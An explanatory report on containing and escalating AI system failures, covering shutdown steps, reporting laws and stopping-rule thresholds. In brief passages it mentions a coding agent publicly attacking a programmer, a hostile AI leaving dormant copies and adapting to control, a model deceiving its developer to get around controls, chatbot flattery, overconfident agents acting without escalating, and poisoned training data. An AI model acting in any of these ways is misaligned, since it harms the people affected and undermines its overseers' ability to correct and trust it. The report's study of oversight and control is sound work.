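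Google describes the same problem for services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, one failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget. Google's remedies include longer windows and artificial requests, which for an AI system means fixed test prompts. If an automated judge checks every answer, its false alarms alone could exceed the 0.5% limit, so the retailer has to base the alert on rises in the share of answers flagged.

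Loose targets cause another problem. If an operator requires an agent to complete only 90% of its tasks, the burn rate can't exceed 10 even when every task fails, so an alert set at 14.4 will never fire.

An error budget also counts all failures equally, so the retailer could leak 299 customers' addresses in a month and still meet its target. Burn-rate alerts are therefore best for timeouts, tool errors and malformed outputs, while a severity table covers failures where some cases matter more than others.

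### Seven ways to contain a failure

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) used that term for the restrictions a developer can place on a model after release. They drew on incident response in computer security and on an earlier list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues. The restrictions fall into five categories: limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and shutdown. They wrote about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but an operator can apply the same measures to a support agent. The measures work only while the developer controls access, so they are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public.

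The table lists the steps roughly from lightest to heaviest. The speeds are estimates for controls that the operator has already built and tested.

| Step | Speed | Side effects | How easily can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back to a simpler system | Seconds to minutes | Less helpful answers, and possibly different errors | At once |
| Require human approval | Minutes | Delays and staff costs | At once |
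| Throttle requests or actions | Seconds | Some customers have to wait or go elsewhere | At once |
| Disable a feature | Minutes | Customers lose the feature, and staff get more work | At once |
| Change the prompt | Minutes to write, hours to test | Unrelated answers may change | Easily, if the old prompt is on file |
| Roll back | Minutes to a day | Old bugs return and recent fixes disappear | Easily, unless data formats have changed |
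| Withdraw the system | Seconds to minutes | All users lose it, and software built on it may break | Easily in technical terms, but customers may have left |

A fallback helps only if it avoids the faulty layer. A simpler model that reads the same corrupted returns policy will give the same wrong answer. Human approval works better for actions, such as refunds, than for conversation. Approving 500 refunds a day at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, but approving all 10,000 answers would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

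Throttling reduces the number of failures but not the error rate. If 1.5% of answers are wrong, cutting traffic from 10,000 requests a day to 1,000 reduces wrong answers from 150 to 15, but leaves 9,000 requests unanswered. Throttling makes more sense for an agent that can do a lot of damage quickly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest capping the number of calls a model can make to outside software, which gives people time to intervene.

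Disabling a feature is often the best compromise, because it removes the dangerous action and keeps the rest of the service. But an agent that has lost its refund tool may still promise refunds unless engineers also tell it that the tool is gone.

A prompt change can reach users faster than a rollback, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, but it only makes a fault less likely. It can also do harm, as when word limits made Claude Code slightly worse. A rollback is more dependable if a recent change caused the fault, but it is useless if the fault came from a change elsewhere, and it doesn't undo refunds an agent has already paid. Gradual releases give engineers more time to roll back. Google calculates that a complete failure would use up the monthly error budget (the amount of failure allowed) of a 99.999% service in 26 seconds, but that the budget would last 43 minutes if only 1% of users had received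 the faulty change.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shutdown. A developer can take a model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model. Only destroying it is hard to reverse. A developer can also keep the model running only for approved customers, such as emergency services. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

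The lead doesn't have to try the steps in order. The right step is the lightest one that reliably stops the harm, so when addresses leak, the lead goes straight to disabling the feature. None of the steps repairs harm already done, so staff still have to find and contact the affected customers.

### Tests for returning to service

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to remove the root cause, verify the repair before putting a system back into use, and monitor it afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA add that operators should verify and strengthen an agent's containment before letting it resume. In a plan for catastrophes, Gruetzemacher (2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*) explains that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger. A hostile AI system might also have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere.

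For a support agent, reasonable tests would be:

1. Engineers can reproduce the failure in the old version and can't in the repaired one.
2. The repaired version passes enough replays to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.
3. The usual test questions reveal no new faults.
4. A small share of customers uses the repaired version first, while staff check more answers than usual.
5. The containment step remains ready for use if the failure returns.

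Engineers can learn more in a few minutes by asking the question in 50 different ways than by waiting for complaints. Only six customers a day ask about the kettle, and even if all six get right answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

A team that can't find the cause may still be able to restore part of the service safely, for example by letting the agent prepare refunds that staff then approve. If complaints continue after a repair, the team shouldn't assume that the repair failed, since there may be a second fault, as there was in Claude Code.

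### What developers have put in writing

AI companies now use most of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. OpenAI changed a prompt and rolled back a model, xAI disabled Grok on X, and Replit restricted what its agent could access. The companies' written rules for when to use these measures are much weaker.

After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better procedures were possible.

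The frameworks were especially vague about escalation. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and the documents didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. An employee who believed a model had become too dangerous would often have had no measurable limit to cite and no named person to tell.

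These scores measure documents, and a company may respond better or worse than its framework suggests. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by one of the reviewers, and scoring involved judgement. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the 2025 results may not match the current texts. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The frameworks concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company could follow its framework fully and still have no rule for a chatbot that flatters its users.

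Organisations that only use AI don't seem to be better prepared. In *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that many have tested plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents. Experts in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks as the third most cost-effective priority in AI security.

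### Who may order a stop?

Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may keep the authority to shut down critical services. They advise every organisation to write down which roles can disconnect or shut down its systems, and to let incident staff choose containment steps themselves. The retailer could sensibly let its on-call engineer take any easily reversed step and let its incident lead withdraw the agent. After a Level 1 failure, only a senior manager would be able to restart it. Stopping the agent would then be easier than restarting it, which is safer when nobody knows the cause.

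An operator that rents its model has only part of this authority. It can switch off its own agent, but only the provider can repair or roll back the model. The provider can also withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model in an emergency, and to plan fallbacks with their customers.

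Commercial pressure makes people with this authority less willing to use it. A shutdown costs money and damages the operator's reputation, and customers may move to a competitor that kept running. O'Brien and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as more businesses build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but hardly anyone depended on either. The two Cruise executives who decided against grounding the fleet were also responsible for the business, although that doesn't prove they decided for financial reasons.

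An independent risk officer could counter that pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described such a role in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit.

Automatic stops are another defence, because nobody has to argue for them during the incident. O'Brien and colleagues recommend them when a failure develops too fast for people to respond or when a system crosses a threshold the company committed to in advance. They keep manual stops for cases the thresholds miss. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends automatic breakers that reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange, for accidental failures, but deliberate, authorised steps for an AI system that intentionally resists control, because it may adapt to each step.

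A company under commercial pressure can still set the automatic threshold so high that it is never reached. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest outside support for the decision to stop, such as regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives, so that a cautious company doesn't lose its customers to a less cautious one.

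## What do reporting laws require, and which failures do they miss?

Laws could provide some of that outside support, because a company can't quietly raise a threshold that a legislature has set. As of December 2026, few AI laws do this. The EU plans to make operators suspend dangerous systems, but it has postponed that rule until at least December 2027. The duties already in force apply mainly to developers of the most capable models. Most of these duties require only a report, usually after serious harm, so a failure that does a little harm to very many people can go unreported.

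### Stopping and reporting under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. It calls operators "deployers". The "provider" is the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, even if it rents the underlying model from someone else.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online edition of the Act, contains two separate duties for operators:

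- Stop: an operator with reason to think that normal use of the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it, and must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.
- Report: an operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

The duty to suspend an AI system depends on what the system is likely to do next, while the duty to report depends on harm already done, so an operator can have one duty without the other. If tests show that a system for dispatching ambulances could send crews to the wrong address, its operator has to suspend it before anyone gets hurt. If someone dies because a crew was sent to the wrong address, but the cause was one corrupted map entry that staff have since repaired, the operator has to report the death but may be able to keep the system running.

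The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a significant drop in accuracy as an example of a malfunction, but nobody has to report a malfunction that leads to none of these harms. Operators must inform the provider of a serious incident "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the operator takes over the provider's duties.

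The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, and they may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance counts software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations, so a provider that wants to roll back a high-risk system after a serious incident may have to tell the regulator first. Suspending the system avoids this problem because it leaves the evidence intact.

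### Which EU duties are in force?

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems. Operators' duties to suspend and report start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Article 73, which requires providers to report, is in a different chapter that the EU did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so probably no provider has to report under Article 73 yet. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also give the 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting. The Commission had not published its final guidance by late July 2026, according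 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vehicles have their own safety rules, so a crash like Cruise's would not trigger Article 73. A retailer's support assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

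The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, are already in force. Since 2 August 2025, providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports, but providers can choose another way to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

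| What happened | Deadline for high-risk systems (Article 73) | Deadline for general-purpose models (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also harms the public's shared interests in several EU countries | 2 days | None of its own |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | None of its own | 5 days |
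| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root-cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses.

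The code does not list any kind of incident that requires a provider to withdraw its model. Providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether their models meet them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order recalls of general-purpose models.

### California's limits and the EU's rules for banks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but does not require them to stop running the models involved. As signed, the law gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

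Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the law's thresholds are high. One trigger is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The only trigger that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. In their example, a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm falls below the numerical thresholds.

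The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, has much lower limits. Whether a firm has to report an IT incident depends on a combination of measures, including whether it:

- affects more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients;
- lasts longer than 24 hours;
- affects two or more EU countries;
- costs more than €100,000.

DORA also requires firms to count incidents together if they have the same root cause. Suppose one faulty update takes a bank's assistant offline four times, each time for a different 3% of users. Each failure is below the 10% limit, but together they affect 12%. A firm that recorded each failure separately would miss that the total is over the limit. But DORA was written for IT failures, so it is less clear that a bank would have to count fluent wrong answers from an assistant that is otherwise working.

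### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed their own escalation procedure, drawing on AI laws and on rules from health, finance, aviation and other fields. It has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation? This applies if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if its weights leak, or if its developer loses control of it.
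4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The procedure determines whether governments need to respond together. "Escalate" means that they do, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means only that no international response is needed. The team applied it to ten incidents:

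| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
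| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk, but no severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
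| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border and irreversible |
| A pro-Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border and irreversible |

Five incidents escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear.

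The team acknowledges that some of its results depended on judgement. It escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm once it had grouped related events, although neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm on the numerical scale. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no way to add those scores up, so a stricter assessor could have escalated three incidents instead of five.

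Ten incidents are also too few to show how often such a procedure fails. The sample contained no ordinary minor failures, so it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. The team applied its own procedure to the incidents, but not the AI Act or SB 53. Its criticisms of those laws are based on their text as of April 2026. They are good evidence that the gaps exist, but they don't show how many real failures fall into them.

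### Four reasons why triggers miss failures

Most legal triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may discover that someone has copied its model's weights or that the model has explained how to make a weapon, but it usually can't see what that person does next. Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before harm is confirmed when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. The World Health Organization's rules do this for smallpox by requiring notification of even a single case. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap by making stolen weights reportable within five days, whether or not anyone has used them, but it has no similar trigger for when a model helps someone make a weapon.

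Assessing each event separately also leads to missed failures. Thousands of Grok users, acting independently, used it to produce sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score Level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, while the whole set would reach Level 4 or 5. Some of the images showed children, and even one such image is grave. The team therefore wants severity scores to account for who the victim is.

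Even added together, the images would not have triggered a report under some laws. An image generator isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the harm doesn't meet SB 53's thresholds for deaths and property damage. Under the code of practice, a provider would have 15 days to report the images if it treated them as one infringement of fundamental rights or as serious harm to people's mental health. The code lets providers report similar serious incidents together, but it doesn't tell them to add up minor ones.

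Since 2 December 2026, EU law has directly banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This in effect requires a provider without such safeguards to fix or withdraw the system, however many images it has made. The ban also covers realistic depictions of identifiable people in sexually explicit activities, but not sexualised images that show neither intimate parts nor such activities.

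Companies also have trouble testing whether they have crossed some thresholds. To apply the AI Act's trigger on fundamental rights, a developer has to list the relevant laws, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of it in its own data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined terms in the Act's definition. The Commission's draft guidance helps a little by limiting the trigger to significant, large-scale interference, such as a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but don't cover moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's approach, which sets several measurable limits at levels that firms reach in practice.

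Their last reason is that the laws cover events, while some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic found potential for severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure shows that a chatbot caused the problem in any given case. If one did contribute, the harm has no start date and no single incident to report. It also occurs constantly in many countries, so a rule about international spread would either never apply or apply all the time and soon become meaningless.

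### Escalating when the rate changes

Gomez and colleagues propose treating ongoing harm as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. They set out three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm, so that different companies' figures are comparable.
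2. Measure those harms continuously instead of in occasional studies.
3. Set limits for sudden spikes, sustained rises and the overall level of each harm.

The proposal is essentially a control chart for harm to the public, so a steady rate of 0.07% would never trigger its alarm for change, even though that rate represents half a million people. If ChatGPT's user base grew by a fifth, another 100,000 people would show these signs at the same rate. The limit on the overall level is therefore essential, but it is also the hardest to agree on, because somebody has to decide how many people is too many.

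Alarms triggered by changes in the count would be too sensitive at this scale. If the 500,000 cases were independent, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of only about 700. An alarm set at three standard deviations would flag a rise of about 2,100 people, or 0.4%. A minor update to the software that detects these signs could easily cause a rise of that size. The alarm would need a minimum size of change, and companies would have to report changes to their detection software along with the counts.

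Nobody can set such limits yet, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things and both published one-off studies. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will choose their own baselines unless regulators first agree on definitions and collect enough data, probably from several companies. They have not tested the method on real data, so its detection delay and false-alarm rate are unknown.

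### The case for narrow triggers

Regulators have good reasons to keep reporting requirements narrow. The Commission's draft guidance says that limiting reports to serious incidents has a "filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action. After each report, Article 73 requires the national authority to notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. If every ChatGPT user with possible signs of psychosis or mania counted as an incident, OpenAI would file 500,000 reports a week. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 2,100 full-time officials, who could easily overlook the few reports that mattered.

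Companies already have overlapping reporting duties. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, an energy company that suffers a significant cyber incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The AI Act limits duplication by requiring companies with equivalent duties elsewhere to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Broader reporting triggers would add to this work while the same staff are trying to contain the failure.

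The case for narrow triggers is stronger for a duty to stop than for a duty to report, because an unnecessary suspension takes a service away from everyone who relies on it, rather than just taking some staff time. The AI Act nevertheless requires operators to suspend a system on a reasonable belief that it is dangerous, even if it has not yet caused harm. That is sensible for high-risk systems, but applying the same rule to every chatbot would probably cause many needless shutdowns.

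The burden of reporting is a good argument against reporting every minor event, but a weak one against reporting totals. One weekly figure could replace 500,000 reports, and one report could have covered all the Grok images. The first aim in the Commission's draft guidance is an early warning system for harmful patterns. Narrow triggers also conflict with that aim, because a pattern of minor failures may never include a serious incident.

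Voluntary reporting is unlikely to fill the gap because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the developers who can see most early signs of trouble have the least incentive to report them. Even complete data from developers would miss some failures. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the linked Russian campaigns, which would not have shown up in AI companies' own logs.

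## Where should escalation thresholds be set?

The law leaves most thresholds to operators. They can calculate a threshold from the probability that a fault is systemic, the harm that a stop would prevent, and the harm that a needless stop would cause.

### The stopping rule

Let q be the probability that a failure comes from a systemic fault. Let L be the harm avoided by stopping now if it does, and C the cost of stopping if it doesn't. A stop gains L with probability q and wastes C with probability 1 − q, so it is worthwhile when

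qL > (1 − q)C

which rearranges to

q > C / (C + L)

Even a justified stop costs something, so L is the harm avoided minus that cost.

Suppose a needless shutdown of the retailer's assistant would cost $50,000. If a justified one would save $2 million, the threshold is 50,000/2,050,000, or about 2.4%. If it would save only $20,000, the threshold is about 71%. In the earlier Bayesian example, one bad output among 1,000 put the probability of a fault at about 6%. The retailer should therefore shut the assistant down in the first case and keep it running in the second. A second bad output would raise the probability to 97% and justify a shutdown in both.

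Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule that Pauker and Kassirer derived, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

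Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula double-counts harm if the definition of the disease already includes the harm that treatment should prevent. Operators can easily make this mistake, because a systemic failure is by definition one that does unacceptable harm. They can avoid it by defining q as the probability of a specific fault, such as one that spoils 1 output in 200, and L as the harm this fault would go on to do.

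L covers only future harm. If a fault does $10,000 of damage a day and the operator would otherwise notice it after 30 days, stopping it today avoids $300,000 of damage, however much it has already done. For agents, the daily figure may be too low. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone detects them.

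### Cheaper steps and more evidence

An operator can often do something between carrying on and shutting down. Suppose the retailer can require staff to approve every refund, which costs $2,000 if it proves needless and prevents 80% of the harm. If c is the cost of this step and r the share of harm it prevents, the step beats doing nothing when q exceeds c/(c + rL). A full shutdown adds C − c to the cost and prevents only the remaining harm, so it beats the cheaper step when q exceeds

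(C − c) / ((C − c) + (1 − r)L)

| Best response | If L is $2 million | If L is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | q below 0.12% | q below 11% |
| Require approval | q from 0.12% to 11% | q from 11% to 92% |
| Shut down | q above 11% | q above 92% |

At 6%, the retailer with $2 million at stake should now require approval instead of shutting down. A good containment step therefore raises the threshold for a full shutdown but greatly lowers the threshold for intervening at all.

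The basic rule also assumes that the operator has to decide immediately, just as Pauker and Kassirer's model assumes that no further test is available. Suppose staff could check another 1,000 outputs in two hours. A fault that spoils 1 in 200 outputs would leave all 1,000 clean only 0.7% of the time, so the check would almost always reveal it. If the $2 million of harm builds up evenly over ten days, a two-hour delay costs about $17,000 if the fault exists, or $1,000 on average at a probability of 6%. An immediate shutdown would waste $50,000 in the 94% of cases with no fault, or $47,000 on average. Waiting is much better here, and would be worse only if the fault did harm more than about 47 times as fast. Some agents can do harm that quickly, so the safest choice is often to restrict the system first and then check.

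### Irreversible harm

L includes the whole harm from a failure unless staff can reverse it, in which case L includes only the cost of putting it right. Correcting a mistaken $40 refund, for example, may cost a few dollars of staff time.

Some people would also give permanent harm extra weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight in their formula, for patients who care more about one bad outcome than another. If w is the weight, the stopping threshold becomes C/(C + wL). With C at $50,000 and L at $20,000, a weight of 10 lowers the threshold from 71% to 20%. The retailer can't use data to establish that 10 is the right weight, because the choice is ethical.

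Stopping can do irreversible harm too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The operator of an ambulance dispatch system would have to include delayed ambulances in C.

### One event or a rate?

In the Bayesian example, the number of failures that justifies a shutdown depends on how many outputs staff have checked:

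| Outputs checked | Failures needed if L is $2 million | Failures needed if L is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 3 |

This is a rate trigger because it compares failures with the number of outputs checked. A one-event trigger makes sense when a single failure would justify escalating at any realistic number of outputs. This is true when the harm is very large, when the first step takes very little effort, or when the failure almost never occurs without a lasting fault.

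The leaked address from the earlier example meets the first two conditions. Disabling order lookup sent about 250 lookups to staff, which cost $1,500 at $6 each. If a shared fault would do another $300,000 of harm, disabling the feature is worthwhile when the probability of such a fault is above 0.5%, and after one confirmed leak it is surely higher than that. Disabling the feature was the right decision, even though the leak turned out to be an isolated glitch.

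Escalating after a single event works badly if the event happens by chance in normal use. Suppose a model swears at a customer once in 100,000 answers. A retailer whose model gives 10,000 answers a day would see this about every ten days even if nothing new had gone wrong, so it should count these events and escalate based on their rate. A small shop with 50 answers a day would see one about every five and a half years, and could reasonably investigate each. The stakes also differ between operators. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the same kind of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, and that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the harm is minor.

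### What if q and L are guesses?

The obvious objection to the formula is that nobody knows q or L. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, few doctors use it, for the related reason that its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on.

But an operator can't avoid the guesses by choosing a round number. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains that a doctor deciding under uncertainty must have some probability at which treating and not treating are equally attractive. Any fixed threshold sets such a probability and so implies a ratio of L to C.

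Working out the cost ratio that a threshold implies can show that the threshold is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its probability of success falls below 90%, and an agent that summarises text when it falls below 50%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the best threshold for a well-calibrated agent is 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of asking a person and c_w is the cost of a wrong action. This is the stopping rule again, with C equal to c_l and L equal to c_w − c_l. The 90% threshold therefore implies that a medical error costs only ten times as much as asking a doctor. That ratio is far too low for many errors, and a hospital would probably notice this if it wrote the ratio down.

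Rough guesses are also often good enough. With a shutdown cost of $50,000, a rule of stopping after two failures in 1,000 outputs, but not after one, is correct for any L between about $1,500 and $780,000. The starting probability of a fault can matter more. If the operator had put it at 0.5% instead of 2%, one failure in 1,000 would give a probability of 1.7%, which is below the 2.4% threshold for a $2 million loss. An operator can try high and low values for each guess. If the decision changes, a cheap restriction is sensible while staff gather evidence.

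### Agents that set their own thresholds

An agent applies an implicit threshold whenever it acts without asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time.

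The models' escalation thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to escalate even when stated accuracy was very high. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's. An operator who switches models may therefore change the escalation threshold without knowing it.

Most models were also overconfident, overestimating their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. If the right threshold is 75% and an agent overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points, it will act whenever its true accuracy is above 65%.

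Stating in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped when the model was also allowed to reason. With a wrong answer counted as four times as bad, the two changes together raised GPT-5-mini's share of right choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model improved from 62.0% to 78.8%. After fine-tuning on worked examples of this calculation, the Qwen model was right almost every time, but its accuracy fell to about 84% when the prompt no longer stated how reliable the prediction was. Operators seldom know that reliability for a new request, so 84% is probably closer to what they would get. They should test when an agent escalates before relying on it to do so, and use ordinary code for triggers that fire on a single event.

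### How many alarms are false?

Suppose an operator runs 200 control charts, one for each product or document, and checks each daily. At the usual false-alarm rate of 0.27%, stable charts produce

200 × 365 × 0.0027 ≈ 197

false alarms a year. If four real faults occur and the charts catch 90% of them, 3.6 of about 201 alarms are genuine, or 1.8%. Better detection hardly helps, since catching all four faults would raise the share only to 2%.

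The stopping rule doesn't justify a shutdown after such an alarm, even with $2 million at stake, because 1.8% is below the 2.4% threshold. The alarm does justify an hour of an engineer's time. Checking the 197 false alarms would take about five working weeks a year, which is manageable for a large operator. The greater danger is that engineers will stop looking carefully after finding nothing 55 times in a row.

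Security teams have a much worse version of this problem. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of which corresponded to real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes such figures to the base rate, because even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare enough.

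Wider limits reduce false alarms but slow detection. With limits at four standard deviations instead of three, 200 charts would give about five false alarms a year if the rates followed a normal distribution, and somewhat more with small counts. In the earlier example, where the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.6%, the average time to detection would grow from 14 days to more than two months.

A second, automatic check takes less time. When a chart raises an alarm, software could run a set of test questions on that product before calling anyone. If the check rules out 95% of false alarms and confirms 90% of real faults, engineers get about 13 calls a year, a quarter of them for real faults.

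### How people respond to frequent alarms

Anthropic's test of Claude Code comes closest to the operator's problem. The agent used to ask for permission by default before running a command. According to Hyrax, a site for software developers, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall.

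Anthropic used this result to justify making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its data on ordinary use also support the result, though less clearly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do seem to pay attention when the agent asks less often and the question is worth reading.

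Hospitals have studied alert fatigue for longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders to 112 clinicians, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats for the same patient. Response rates to six new reminders did not decline over time, so overload and repetition seem to matter more than familiarity. However, the study did not assign reminders at random, and clinicians who received more of them may have had more complicated patients.

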